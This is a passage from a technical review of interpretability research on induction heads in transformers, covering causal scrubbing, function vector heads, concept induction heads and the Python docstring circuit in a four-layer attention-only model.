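After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a mistake in the software behind the composition diagram. To save time with large matrices, their code multiplied them in a different order, as in the eigenvalue test. It did the same for the Frobenius norm, where this shortcut is not valid. For example, take

A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

AB has a single nonzero entry, 1, so its norm is 1, but BA is all zeros, so its norm is 0. Yet all the eigenvalues of both products are 0.

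The code had accidentally calculated something closer to a detector for induction. It measured how much a later head's queries use the directions in which an earlier head writes, as the induction circuit requires. The measure therefore responded strongly to the previous-token head and filtered out most other composition.

The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows more composition elsewhere than the original did, mainly because two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The minimal circuit is therefore an incomplete description of at least those two heads. The bug affected only this diagram, so the results from the tests on random tokens and the eigenvalues still hold.

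### How much of the behaviour the simple account explains

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter way to test an explanation of a mechanism. Each explanation implies that some inputs to some parts of the model don't matter. The researchers replace those inputs with activations from an unrelated text and check whether the model still performs as well. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this test to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and two induction heads in total.

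They measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to be useful. It was 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The percentages below show how much of this 0.053 gap each account recovered. The first three columns of figures come from testing each account's claims about queries, keys and values separately, and the last from testing them together.

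| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: keys come from the previous-token head, queries and values from embeddings | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Refined 1: all first-layer heads count, but only through their typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Refined 2: queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
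| Refined 3: queries and keys use the exact output of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Refined 4: as refined 2, but for queries, three of those heads attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

(The introduction to the post gives 89% for the refined account, which matches none of these results.)

The simple account is least accurate for the queries. Many first-layer heads attend largely to the current token and add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads' queries depend on both these copies and the original embedding, so this model uses Q-composition as well as K-composition.

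The improvement from three tokens suggests that the heads respond more strongly when more of the context matches. For example, in "Mrs. Durs", matching both "D" and "urs" is stronger evidence for "ley" than matching "urs" alone. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

The last two accounts differ in how they treat three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. When "Democratic" appears a second time, for example, each of these heads attends to both occurrences. All the copies have the same embedding, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token. Refined account 4 uses this fact to explain more of what the heads do, though it recovers slightly less of the loss than account 3. Account 3 recovers 91% partly because it leaves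 four heads untouched and doesn't explain how they work.

The 35% score isn't the share of the benefit that the simple circuit provides, because activations from an unrelated text add wrong information as well as removing the right information. This may make a partly correct account look worse than it is. Still, the results show that the simple circuit is a poor substitute for the real heads, even in a model with no MLP layers.

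### Position outside the residual stream

Besides lacking MLP layers, the attention-only models of 2021 had a less noticed simplification. They added the position signal only to the queries and keys, so a head could use positions to decide where to attend but could not copy a position and pass it on.

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding at the start, so positions are in the stream and heads can move them around. This allows a different kind of induction, which Elhage and colleagues call pointer arithmetic, and of which they saw evidence in GPT-2. In "plum door seven plum", it would work like this:

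1. At position 4, a first-layer head attends to the earlier "plum" and copies its position, 1, into the stream.
2. A second-layer head reads that position into its query, and its QK circuit shifts it forward by one.
3. The query now matches the key at position 2, and the head copies "door".

This kind of induction head uses no previous-token head and composes through the queries instead of the keys, so a researcher who tested only for K-composition with a previous-token head could miss it. The 2021 models build induction through K-composition partly because a design choice ruled out this alternative. Redwood's model used the same type of position signal, so its results do not test the alternative either. However, rotary position encoding, which is popular in later models, also keeps position out of the residual stream. In this respect, the small models resemble many later ones more than GPT-2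 does.

### Two synthetic tasks from 2025

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, asked how training produces the circuit. They trained a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs on lists of item–label pairs. Each list ended with one of the items, and the model had to give its label. The residual stream contained positional information, so pointer arithmetic was possible in principle, but on this small task training produced the familiar circuit, in which the first head attends to the previous position and the second uses what the first retrieved.

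Muşat and colleagues simplified the model further for their mathematical analysis. Each layer appends its output to the stream instead of adding it, so different pieces of information never overlap, and the heads have no value matrices. With items of D numbers each, this model has 28D² weights. The researchers proved that training changes these weights along only 19 directions, however large D is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the whole data distribution, and that rotating the items, labels or positions leaves that distribution unchanged. Under these conditions, training treats all coordinates alike, so each block of weights stays a multiple of a fixed simple matrix, and 19 multipliers describe the whole model.

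In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label whose retrieved item matches it, and the third copies that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained these three alone, the circuit formed slightly faster than in the full model, so the other 16 were not needed for it to form.

They then proved how long the three take to form if nothing else can change and the inputs are at right angles to one another. Output copying forms first, after a time proportional to the number of pairs, N. Matching follows, then attention to the previous token, both after a time proportional to N². The trained model carries out these steps in the opposite order. Before training, the attention layers return an average of everything in the list. This average includes the correct label, so copying it reduces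 the error a little. The second layer gains from attending to the right label only once copying is in place, and the first layer's signal becomes strong only after that. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which start from random weights and train on text that is far from symmetrical.

Some tasks related to induction seem to need more than two layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies a version in which the model repeats the induction step k times. In "baebcabebdea", the last "a" leads back to the previous "a", which is followed by "b". A second step goes from that "b" to the one before it, which is followed by "c", so the answer for k = 2 is "c". Sanford and colleagues mention a lower bound on depth that grows with the logarithm of k but depends on an unproved conjecture.

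D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, studied a task in which each token depends on the token k places before it. The lag, k, is fixed within a sequence but varies from one sequence to another. The probabilities that link the two tokens are the same in all sequences, so a model can store them in its weights, but it has to infer the lag from each sequence.

D'Angelo and colleagues wrote out the weights of a three-layer attention-only transformer that does this. For possible lags of 1, 2 and 3, it works as follows:

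1. At every position, a first-layer head attends to the tokens one, two and three places back, in proportion to how likely each was to lead to the current token. If those probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the attention weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The head writes these weights into the stream as evidence for each lag.
2. Three second-layer heads collect this evidence from the whole sequence. Each reads every third position, which keeps the evidence for different lags from getting mixed up.
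3. A third-layer head adds up the evidence and attends to the token at the lag with the highest total, counted back from the position to predict. The output layer turns that token into probabilities for the next one.

This works only if the true lag collects the most evidence on average. They proved this for some special cases, including any choice between two lags, and checked the rest numerically.

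On sequences of 128 tokens, the constructed model and trained three-layer models both performed as well as choosing the most likely lag by direct calculation. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads tested, and adding more than three layers brought no improvement. The need for a third layer was found by experiment, and no proof rules out a two-layer solution.

In the first and third layers, the trained models' attention patterns were nearly identical to those of the construction. The second layer was less clear. When it had only one head, trained models outperformed the one-head version of the construction, apparently by combining the evidence for several lags in that head. D'Angelo and colleagues could not interpret how the models did this.

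## Whether induction heads work the same way when MLPs are present

Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads in large models too, but could explain them from the weights only in small attention-only models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested how far the explanation applies to other models. They hypothesized that induction heads, or heads that work in a similar way, account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Later studies suggest that whether this is true depends heavily on how "in-context learning" is defined.

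### Two meanings of in-context learning

The term usually refers to few-shot learning. A prompt contains several examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to complete a new one. Researchers measure how often it gets the answer right.

The term can also mean that a model predicts tokens better later in a text, when it has more context to use. Olsson and colleagues chose this meaning because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any particular ability. Their in-context learning score is a difference in loss, averaged over many texts:

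score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A model that benefits from context has a negative score, but Olsson and colleagues usually report the improvement as a positive number. An improvement of 0.4 nats means the model gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50, comparing geometric means. They picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

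The improvement ends up at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. The score measures improvement only from token 50 onward, so it may miss much of what large models do with context.

### An abrupt change early in training

Of the study's 34 models, the most useful for the question of MLPs are two series of small models with one to six layers, one series with MLPs and one without. Both have the same width and number of heads per layer as the 2021 models. A "full-scale" series, all with MLPs, runs from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The rest are small models trained only on books and a few models with a modified architecture. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, saving 200 snapshots of each small model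 but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model.

In models with more than one layer, the improvement was less than 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, then rose to roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. This window is perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models. In the same window, induction heads appeared and the loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

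The changes in individual predictions also looked like induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the last token of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict, because the name had occurred before. "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" both times it had appeared earlier, and an induction head would predict "Dursley" again.

The small models with MLPs went through the same change as those without, so MLP layers don't prevent induction heads from forming or noticeably alter when they form. It is harder to show that the heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn to compose layers in general at this point, which would make other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads. Larger models have more heads available for those other mechanisms. With only about 15 snapshots, two changes in a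 large model can also look simultaneous when they aren't.

The constant score after the window doesn't prove that the mechanism stays constant. The loss at token 50 keeps falling as training continues, and a further reduction of 0.4 nats is probably harder from a lower starting point. By the end of training, new mechanisms may be producing part of that reduction.

### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They mixed each key with the one before it, so that in "plum door seven plum" the key at "door" also contains information about the first "plum":

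new key at j = s·(key at j) + (1 − s)·(key at j − 1), where s = sigmoid(α)

Each head has its own learned α, which the sigmoid function turns into a number s between 0 and 1. If s is 0.3, the new key at "door" is 30% the key of "door" and 70% the key of "plum". A query for "plum" can then match this key without a previous-token head.

With these "smeared" keys, a one-layer model showed the abrupt improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack. A two-layer model showed it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model trained the same way. Olsson and colleagues write that the improvement also comes earlier in larger models, but they present only one- and two-layer smeared-key models.

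This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed one thing and the improvement changed too. However, smeared keys help any head that needs information about what came before a source token, not just induction heads. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for the improvement, and that larger models could still use other mechanisms.

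### How the evidence weakens as models grow

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for two claims, using the strongest argument they had in each case:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

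The causal evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models, at many points in training. The main results come from ablations that keep the attention patterns of later heads fixed, so they don't measure how a previous-token head contributes to where an induction head attends. The 2021 test of virtual heads also left out this contribution.

In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the size of the in-context learning score. This seems to happen because some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the context. If removing a head weakens the model's general knowledge of language, the context can improve its predictions more.

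The small models with MLPs gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions that Olsson and colleagues could not explain. In the four-layer model, the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads. In the six-layer model, one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from the others.

Even identical ablation results would be less informative in a model with MLPs. In an attention-only model, if its attention patterns are held fixed, only the heads' terms in the logits can depend on context, and removing a head subtracts its terms, apart from the rescaling by LayerNorm.

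When a model has MLP layers, removing a head can give a misleading measure of its importance in two ways. A head might add a constant amount that keeps some neurons in their normal range. Removing the head would disrupt those neurons, so it would look important even if it carried no useful information. An MLP layer might also use information from two heads but work almost as well with one. Removing either head alone would then have little effect, so both would look unimportant.

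LayerNorm can hide a head's importance even in a model without MLPs. If two heads have similar outputs and one is removed, the final LayerNorm may divide by a smaller number and so amplify the other's output.

Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each run takes more compute, so they estimate that the total compute grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. By that estimate, a full set of ablations for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 10,000 times as much compute as for the 13-million-parameter one.

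### From weights to behaviour

Elhage and colleagues had identified induction heads by multiplying weights together, which doesn't work across MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by what they do on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. A head has to pass two tests:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the current token.
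- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

In small attention-only models, scores on these tests correlate well with measures based on the weights. The tests also work on models that nobody can analyse through their weights. In a replication published with the paper, Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

Two heads can pass both tests in the definition and still work differently. For example, GPT-2's pointer arithmetic produces the same behaviour as the circuit with a previous-token head. Passing the tests shows that a model has heads that do induction, but not how those heads find the right token.

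Induction heads also appear in different layers when MLPs are present. In the attention-only models, they form in the last layer, so their output goes straight to the logits. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form more often in the second-to-last layer. In the full-scale models with 24 and 40 layers, most of them are in the first half of the network, so many later layers can process their output. An account in which induction heads only increase the correct token's logit directly may therefore be incomplete for these models.

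### Heads that translate and match patterns

Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy. Olsson and colleagues describe three examples:

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

(They give the layer of the pattern-matching head as 8 in one place and 26 in another.) The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that goes to the right token on repeated random text, so all three do well on the basic induction test.

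Olsson and colleagues tested the translation head on the same sentence in English, French and German. In the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that matched the upcoming word in meaning, so its attention jumped around where the word order differed. It didn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly. They guess that later layers process its output further.

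The test for the pattern-matching head used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type. With four equally common types, evenly spread attention would put about 25% on those lines. For "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and largely ignored "grey bird", even though it shares the word "bird".

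The simple induction circuit can't pick out the earlier lines whose two words match the current line's words in type. The current token is a colon, and every number follows a colon, so a head that matched only the current token would treat all the earlier lines alike. To choose the right lines, the head's queries and keys must contain information about the types of both words in each line. The attention-only account doesn't explain what computes those types or brings them together at the right position.

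Olsson and colleagues suggest that the head does the same matching and copying as before, but on more abstract representations that earlier layers build. For example, if an earlier layer represents an English word and its French translation similarly, an induction head could match one with the other. This is plausible, but they could not check it because they had no good way to analyse the MLP layers that may help build such representations. They also selected these heads as interesting examples, which show what induction heads can do but not how often they do it.

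### Few-shot learning depends more on other heads

Three years later, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measured few-shot learning directly in 12 models with MLPs: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2. The models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. If the examples pair words with their opposites, an FV head writes something like "give the opposite" into the residual stream. Researchers can add the combined output of such heads to a run with no useful examples, and the model will often do the task anyway. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt used a method from earlier work:

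1. Average each head's output over many prompts for the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with its average from step 1, and measure how much more the model favours the correct answer.

They then compared the top 2% of heads by this measure with the top 2% by induction score. Seven of the 12 models had no heads in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the FV measure.

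This correlation can make ablations misleading, because removing a large group of induction heads also removes some heads that work partly as FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations with the top 2% of the other type left in place. They ablated 1% to 20% of all heads by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. They tested 19 tasks with 100 prompts each, and each prompt had ten examples and one new question.

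In the first set of ablations, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing FV heads. In the second set, removing induction heads had little effect, and in models with more than a billion parameters it did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still greatly reduced accuracy, even with the strongest induction heads in place. The two types had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt think earlier ablation studies attributed effects to induction heads that came from heads doing both jobs.

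The results were different for the loss-based score of Olsson and colleagues. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing FV heads did, although the difference shrank with size. Induction heads can therefore matter for predicting ordinary text while contributing little to few-shot accuracy. This fits the original claim better than it first appears, because Olsson and colleagues never measured few-shot accuracy across tasks. (Yin and Steinhardt describe the 2022 evidence as coming from attention-only models with one to three layers. The study covered far more models than that, though its causal evidence came only from small ones.)

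Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads had large effects in small models, including those with MLPs. In models below 160 million parameters, however, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads or function vector (FV) heads affected the loss-based score no more than removing random heads. Several differences in method might explain the discrepancy. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and kept the attention patterns fixed, whereas Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads and, when removing induction heads, left the strongest FV heads in place.

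### FV heads form later in training

Yin and Steinhardt also looked at eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. The models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so these steps correspond to roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. The 2 billion figure for induction heads is close to the window Olsson and colleagues found.

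The second number may be another reason for caution about the small models of 2022, which trained on only about 10 billion tokens. If FV heads need about as much training in those models as in Pythia, training ended before any could form. Induction heads would then have accounted for most in-context learning in the ablations partly because FV heads, the other main candidate, did not exist yet.

Many FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the FV mechanism and is then partly replaced by it. This would explain why few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear and continues to improve long afterwards.

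Another possibility is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism, and that their induction scores fall only because they take on other functions. The ablations count against this, since removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. However, the idea that induction heads are a stepping stone to FV heads doesn't explain why some FV heads never had high induction scores.

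These results don't isolate the effect of MLP layers, because all 12 models have them and also differ from the small attention-only models in size and length of training. To find out whether FV heads need MLPs, someone would have to train an attention-only model on far more than 10 billion tokens and look for FV heads in it.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues' translation head raises the question of how a head that copies single tokens could translate a word into one with a different number of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four larger models, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and found separate heads for copying whole words. They called these concept induction heads to distinguish them from the familiar token induction heads.

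Their test relies on words made up of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. Write some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the same random tokens and add "w".
2. Make a second version in which other random tokens replace the whole first half, so that "waxwing" no longer occurs there.
3. Take one head's output from the first version, at the token just before the final "w", and insert it at the same place in the second version.
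4. Check whether "ax" becomes more likely after the final "w".

At the position in step 3, the next token is "w", so a head that copies one token at a time should have no information about "ax". A head whose output makes "ax" more likely probably carries the whole word. The heads that did best on this test tended to attend to the last token of the word, where models usually store its meaning. Token induction heads attended to the next token, as in the small attention-only models.

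To see what each type does, Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words followed by a second list to complete, such as the same words in English translation. They removed heads of one type by replacing their outputs with averages, and used 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
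| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

A model can still copy English words after either type of head is ablated, because it can copy them token by token or by meaning. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token induction heads was less clear in Pythia. The two types of head were also less distinct for single-token words, so token induction heads may help translate those words.

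The simple account therefore still describes heads that large models need for exact copying. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7b, which has 1,024 heads, and when they asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. With token induction heads removed, Llama-3-8b was asked to copy a short Python loop and rewrote it as an equivalent one-line expression.

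Concept induction heads seem to represent word meanings independently of language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of these heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". FV heads affected the output language instead. Inserting their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model translate the German word into English.

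The types partly overlap. In both Llama models, the strongest concept induction head is also the strongest FV head. In Llama-2-7b, the head with the third-highest score for copying tokens also attends to the ends of words. The translation head reported in 2022 may have been a similar mixture, since it found the right position in random text but had a low copying score. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept induction heads copied single tokens earlier in training, although this was less clear in Pythia.

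## A four-layer attention-only model that completes Python docstrings

In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied a model twice as deep as the one in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads. They looked for a task that the four-layer model did much better than a similar three-layer one, then worked out which heads were responsible.

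Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, had trained both models and released them for this kind of research. Their training text contained 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of Python code and the rest of natural language. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, two thirds as many as in the 2021 models.

### The task

A docstring is a description at the start of a Python function. In one common style, it has a line for each of the function's arguments (its named inputs), in the same order as in the definition, and each line starts with ":param". Heimersheim and Janiak generated prompts with random words as names and descriptions. This one follows their pattern:

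```
def f(self, load, port, garden, metal, river, mode):
    """summer table example

    :param garden: paper cloud
    :param metal: silver road
    :param
```

The correct next token is "river", because "river" comes after "metal" in the definition. A model could try to find it in at least three ways:

- Look up the argument from the previous docstring line and predict the one that follows it in the definition. This gives "river".
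- Count the lines. The third line should describe the third argument, which gives "garden".
- Rule out the arguments that the docstring has already described and predict the earliest one left, which gives "load".

In an ordinary docstring, which starts with the first argument and skips none, all three methods give the same answer. The model gets about 75% of such prompts right, and Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that it uses at least the first two methods. They added arguments, like "load" and "port" above, so that only the first method would work.

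The model then chose the right argument 56% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice among the six. On average, the logit of the right argument was 0.5 higher than the highest logit among the wrong ones, a gap that makes the right argument about 1.6 times as likely as its closest competitor. The circuit below therefore explains one method the model uses on prompts it often gets wrong.

### Patching activations between prompts

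Heimersheim and Janiak found the circuit through activation patching:

1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace some of the argument names, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how much the logit difference between the right argument and the best wrong one changes.

If the difference falls, the original activation contained information about the replaced names that the model needs for its answer. They used three corruptions: one replaced the answer in the definition ("river"), one replaced the other two relevant names in the definition ("garden" and "metal"), and one replaced those same two names in the docstring. For each corruption, they first patched the residual stream at every layer and position to locate the information. They then patched the outputs of single heads to find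 which heads had moved it.

Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so head 1.4 is in the second of the four layers. With the second corruption, the important position before layer 1 is "metal" in the definition. After layer 1 it is mainly the comma after "metal", after layer 2 it is "river", and after layer 3 it is the final "param". Information about "metal" must have moved three times, and patching single heads showed that head 1.4 made the first move and head 2.0 the second.

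This kind of patching can miss a head if another head supplies the same information. The reverse experiment, which inserts an original activation into a corrupted run, can miss a head that helps only when combined with another head's output. Heimersheim and Janiak ran both versions and presented the most informative plots.

All three corruptions leave the docstring's frame intact, including every "param", so the results show how the model chooses among the argument names, but not why it predicts an argument name at all. The results also depend on the choice of replacement words. At one point, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced "param" with "arg" and got confusing results, because one of the heads treats "param" as a special case.

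### The circuit, head by head

In the example prompt, the main heads do the following:

| Head | Works at | Attends mainly to | Writes | Next head to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | "metal" in the docstring | "param" just before it | a record of "param" | 1.4, in its keys |
| 1.4 | the comma after "metal" in the definition | "metal" | information about "metal" | 2.0, in its values |
| 1.4 | the final "param" | "metal" in the docstring | information about "metal" | 3.0 and 3.6, in their queries |
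| 2.0 | "river" in the definition | the comma before it | information about "metal" | 3.0 and 3.6, in their keys |
| 3.0 and 3.6 | the final "param" | "river" in the definition | "river" | none (goes to the logits) |

Heads 3.0 and 3.6, which Heimersheim and Janiak call argument mover heads, find the answer by matching information about "metal" stored at two positions. The final "param" position stores "metal" as the argument the docstring described last, and the "river" position stores it as the argument that came before "river".

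This resembles induction, but the query and the keys each need an extra step. The current token, "param", doesn't identify any argument, so head 1.4 first has to bring in "metal" from the previous docstring line. It does this as an ordinary induction head, with head 0.2 as its previous-token head. The keys need their extra step because a comma separates the two names in the definition.

The match is far from perfect. The argument mover heads attend to all the argument names, and only about twice as much to the right one, which fits the small logit difference. Heads 1.4 and 2.0 attend to several recent tokens, not just the previous one, so some information about "metal" probably reaches "river" without passing through the comma. Heimersheim and Janiak were less confident about head 0.2, which they identified from its attention pattern and a quick extra experiment.

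Two other heads have supporting roles. One of them, head 0.5, does little more than add a transformed version of the current token's embedding, as several first-layer heads did in Redwood's two-layer model. Patching it changes the logit difference by up to 1.1, but its attention pattern matters little. It attends to copies of the current token, and forcing it to attend only to the current token lowers the logit difference by less than 0.1. An analysis that multiplies out the weights between a later head and the embeddings would have to include this extra route.

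Head 1.2 also responds to repeated tokens. Its output seems to make the argument mover heads attend less to names in the docstring, which lowers the chance of predicting "metal" a second time. The effect is small, at most about 0.2 in the logit difference at any one position.

### One head with several roles

Head 1.4 appears twice in the table because it works as a previous-token head in the definition and as an induction head in the docstring. Heimersheim and Janiak tested it on short sequences with three different words between two copies of the same token. At the second copy, an induction head would attend to the first of the three words, and a previous-token head to the last.

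When the repeated token was "param", or a line break followed by six spaces, the head behaved like an induction head. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, it attended only to the start marker and so was probably inactive.

But the current token doesn't fully determine the head's role. When an equals sign replaced the last of the three words, the head did induction at the comma after all. This may help with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, where the word just before the comma isn't an argument name. Heimersheim and Janiak could not explain how one set of weights produces all these behaviors.

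The head does still more on ordinary training text. For example, at an indented line break, it often attends to an earlier line break with deeper indentation. On 50 code prompts that rely on this pattern, the model's top prediction is always right, but forcing the head to attend to the start marker at that line break reduces its accuracy to 4%. The term "induction head" therefore describes what head 1.4 does at one position in a docstring but leaves out much of its other behavior. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, describes a similar case, an early-layer head that counts characters to measure the width of a line and also has other roles.

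### Position from the causal mask

At the final "param", head 1.4 attends much more to "metal" than to "garden". Both follow an earlier "param", so simple induction would give them equal attention. Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the position signals of the two words and the head's attention hardly changed, which suggests that the head doesn't use those signals to prefer recent tokens.

The information seems to come from head 0.4, which gives nearly the same attention score to every token. The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, and each token's attention weights sum to 1, so tokens further into the text spread their attention over more tokens and give each one less. If the scores were exactly equal, the start marker would get 1/20 of the attention from the 20th token and 1/40 from the 40th. The output of head 0.4 therefore indicates roughly how far into the text each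 token is.

To test this, Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two words. Head 1.4 then attended more to "garden". This is good evidence because the swap reversed the difference in attention instead of only reducing it. The result also means that removing or swapping the position signal isn't enough to rule out positional information.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

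As a final check, Heimersheim and Janiak kept the eight heads described above and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from corrupted prompts. They then tried a few variations:

| Heads that keep their normal output | Right argument chosen |
|---|---|
| The eight-head circuit | 42% |
| The circuit and head 1.0 | 48% |
| The circuit and heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All heads | 56% |
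| All heads except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |
| (Random choice) | 17% |

The circuit keeps about 64% of the full model's advantage over a random choice. This figure is hard to interpret because two heads in the full model make its answers worse. Measured against the 72% in the last comparison, the circuit keeps only 45% of the advantage. The 58% result is also hard to interpret. Those eleven heads slightly outperform the full model partly because the harmful heads no longer interfere, so they don't necessarily reproduce what the full model does. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 also seem to matter only when most other heads are missing.

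The test checks the list of heads but not the connections between them. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for software that reproduces the circuit, notes that Heimersheim and Janiak patched whole heads rather than the specific connections they had identified. A head in the circuit could therefore pass information to another by a route that their account doesn't mention, without changing the accuracy. As a next step, they suggested causal scrubbing, the stricter test that Redwood had used on induction heads.

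The docstring circuit later became a test case for software that finds circuits automatically. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that tests the connections between a model's components. It works backwards from the model's output, replacing each connection's activation with one from a corrupted prompt and deleting the connection if the result barely changes. ACDC recovered the docstring circuit well when it measured the change by the logit difference between argument names, but its results on several tasks depended heavily on the choice of measure and corrupted prompts. ACDC's agreement with the docstring circuit is only modest evidence for that circuit, because the program automates much the same procedure that the circuit's discoverers had carried out by hand, and Heimersheim worked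 on both projects.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) compared the same eight-head manual circuit with one found by another automatic method, using only prompts that the full model gets right. On a measure that gives 0 when all heads are ablated, the automatic circuit scored 0.57, only slightly better than the manual circuit's 0.54, while an augmented version of the manual circuit scored 0.66.

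### LayerNorm in the docstring model

The 2023 account of the circuit doesn't mention LayerNorm, but the model evidently had it. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, Heimersheim (2024) recalled that the researchers had "seriously considered" during the docstring analysis whether the model used LayerNorm in its algorithm, but he didn't say what they concluded. The idea was reasonable because in a model without MLP layers, LayerNorm is the only nonlinear step apart from the attention softmax.

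The model runs normally after each patch, so it recalculates LayerNorm's scales from the changed residual stream instead of freezing them (treating them as constants). This avoids an approximation but makes the results ambiguous, because a patch can change the logit difference by removing information or by changing how strongly LayerNorm scales everything else. The second effect is probably small here, because the saved activations come from nearly identical prompts and should be about as large as the ones they replace.

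### What the missing MLPs made easier

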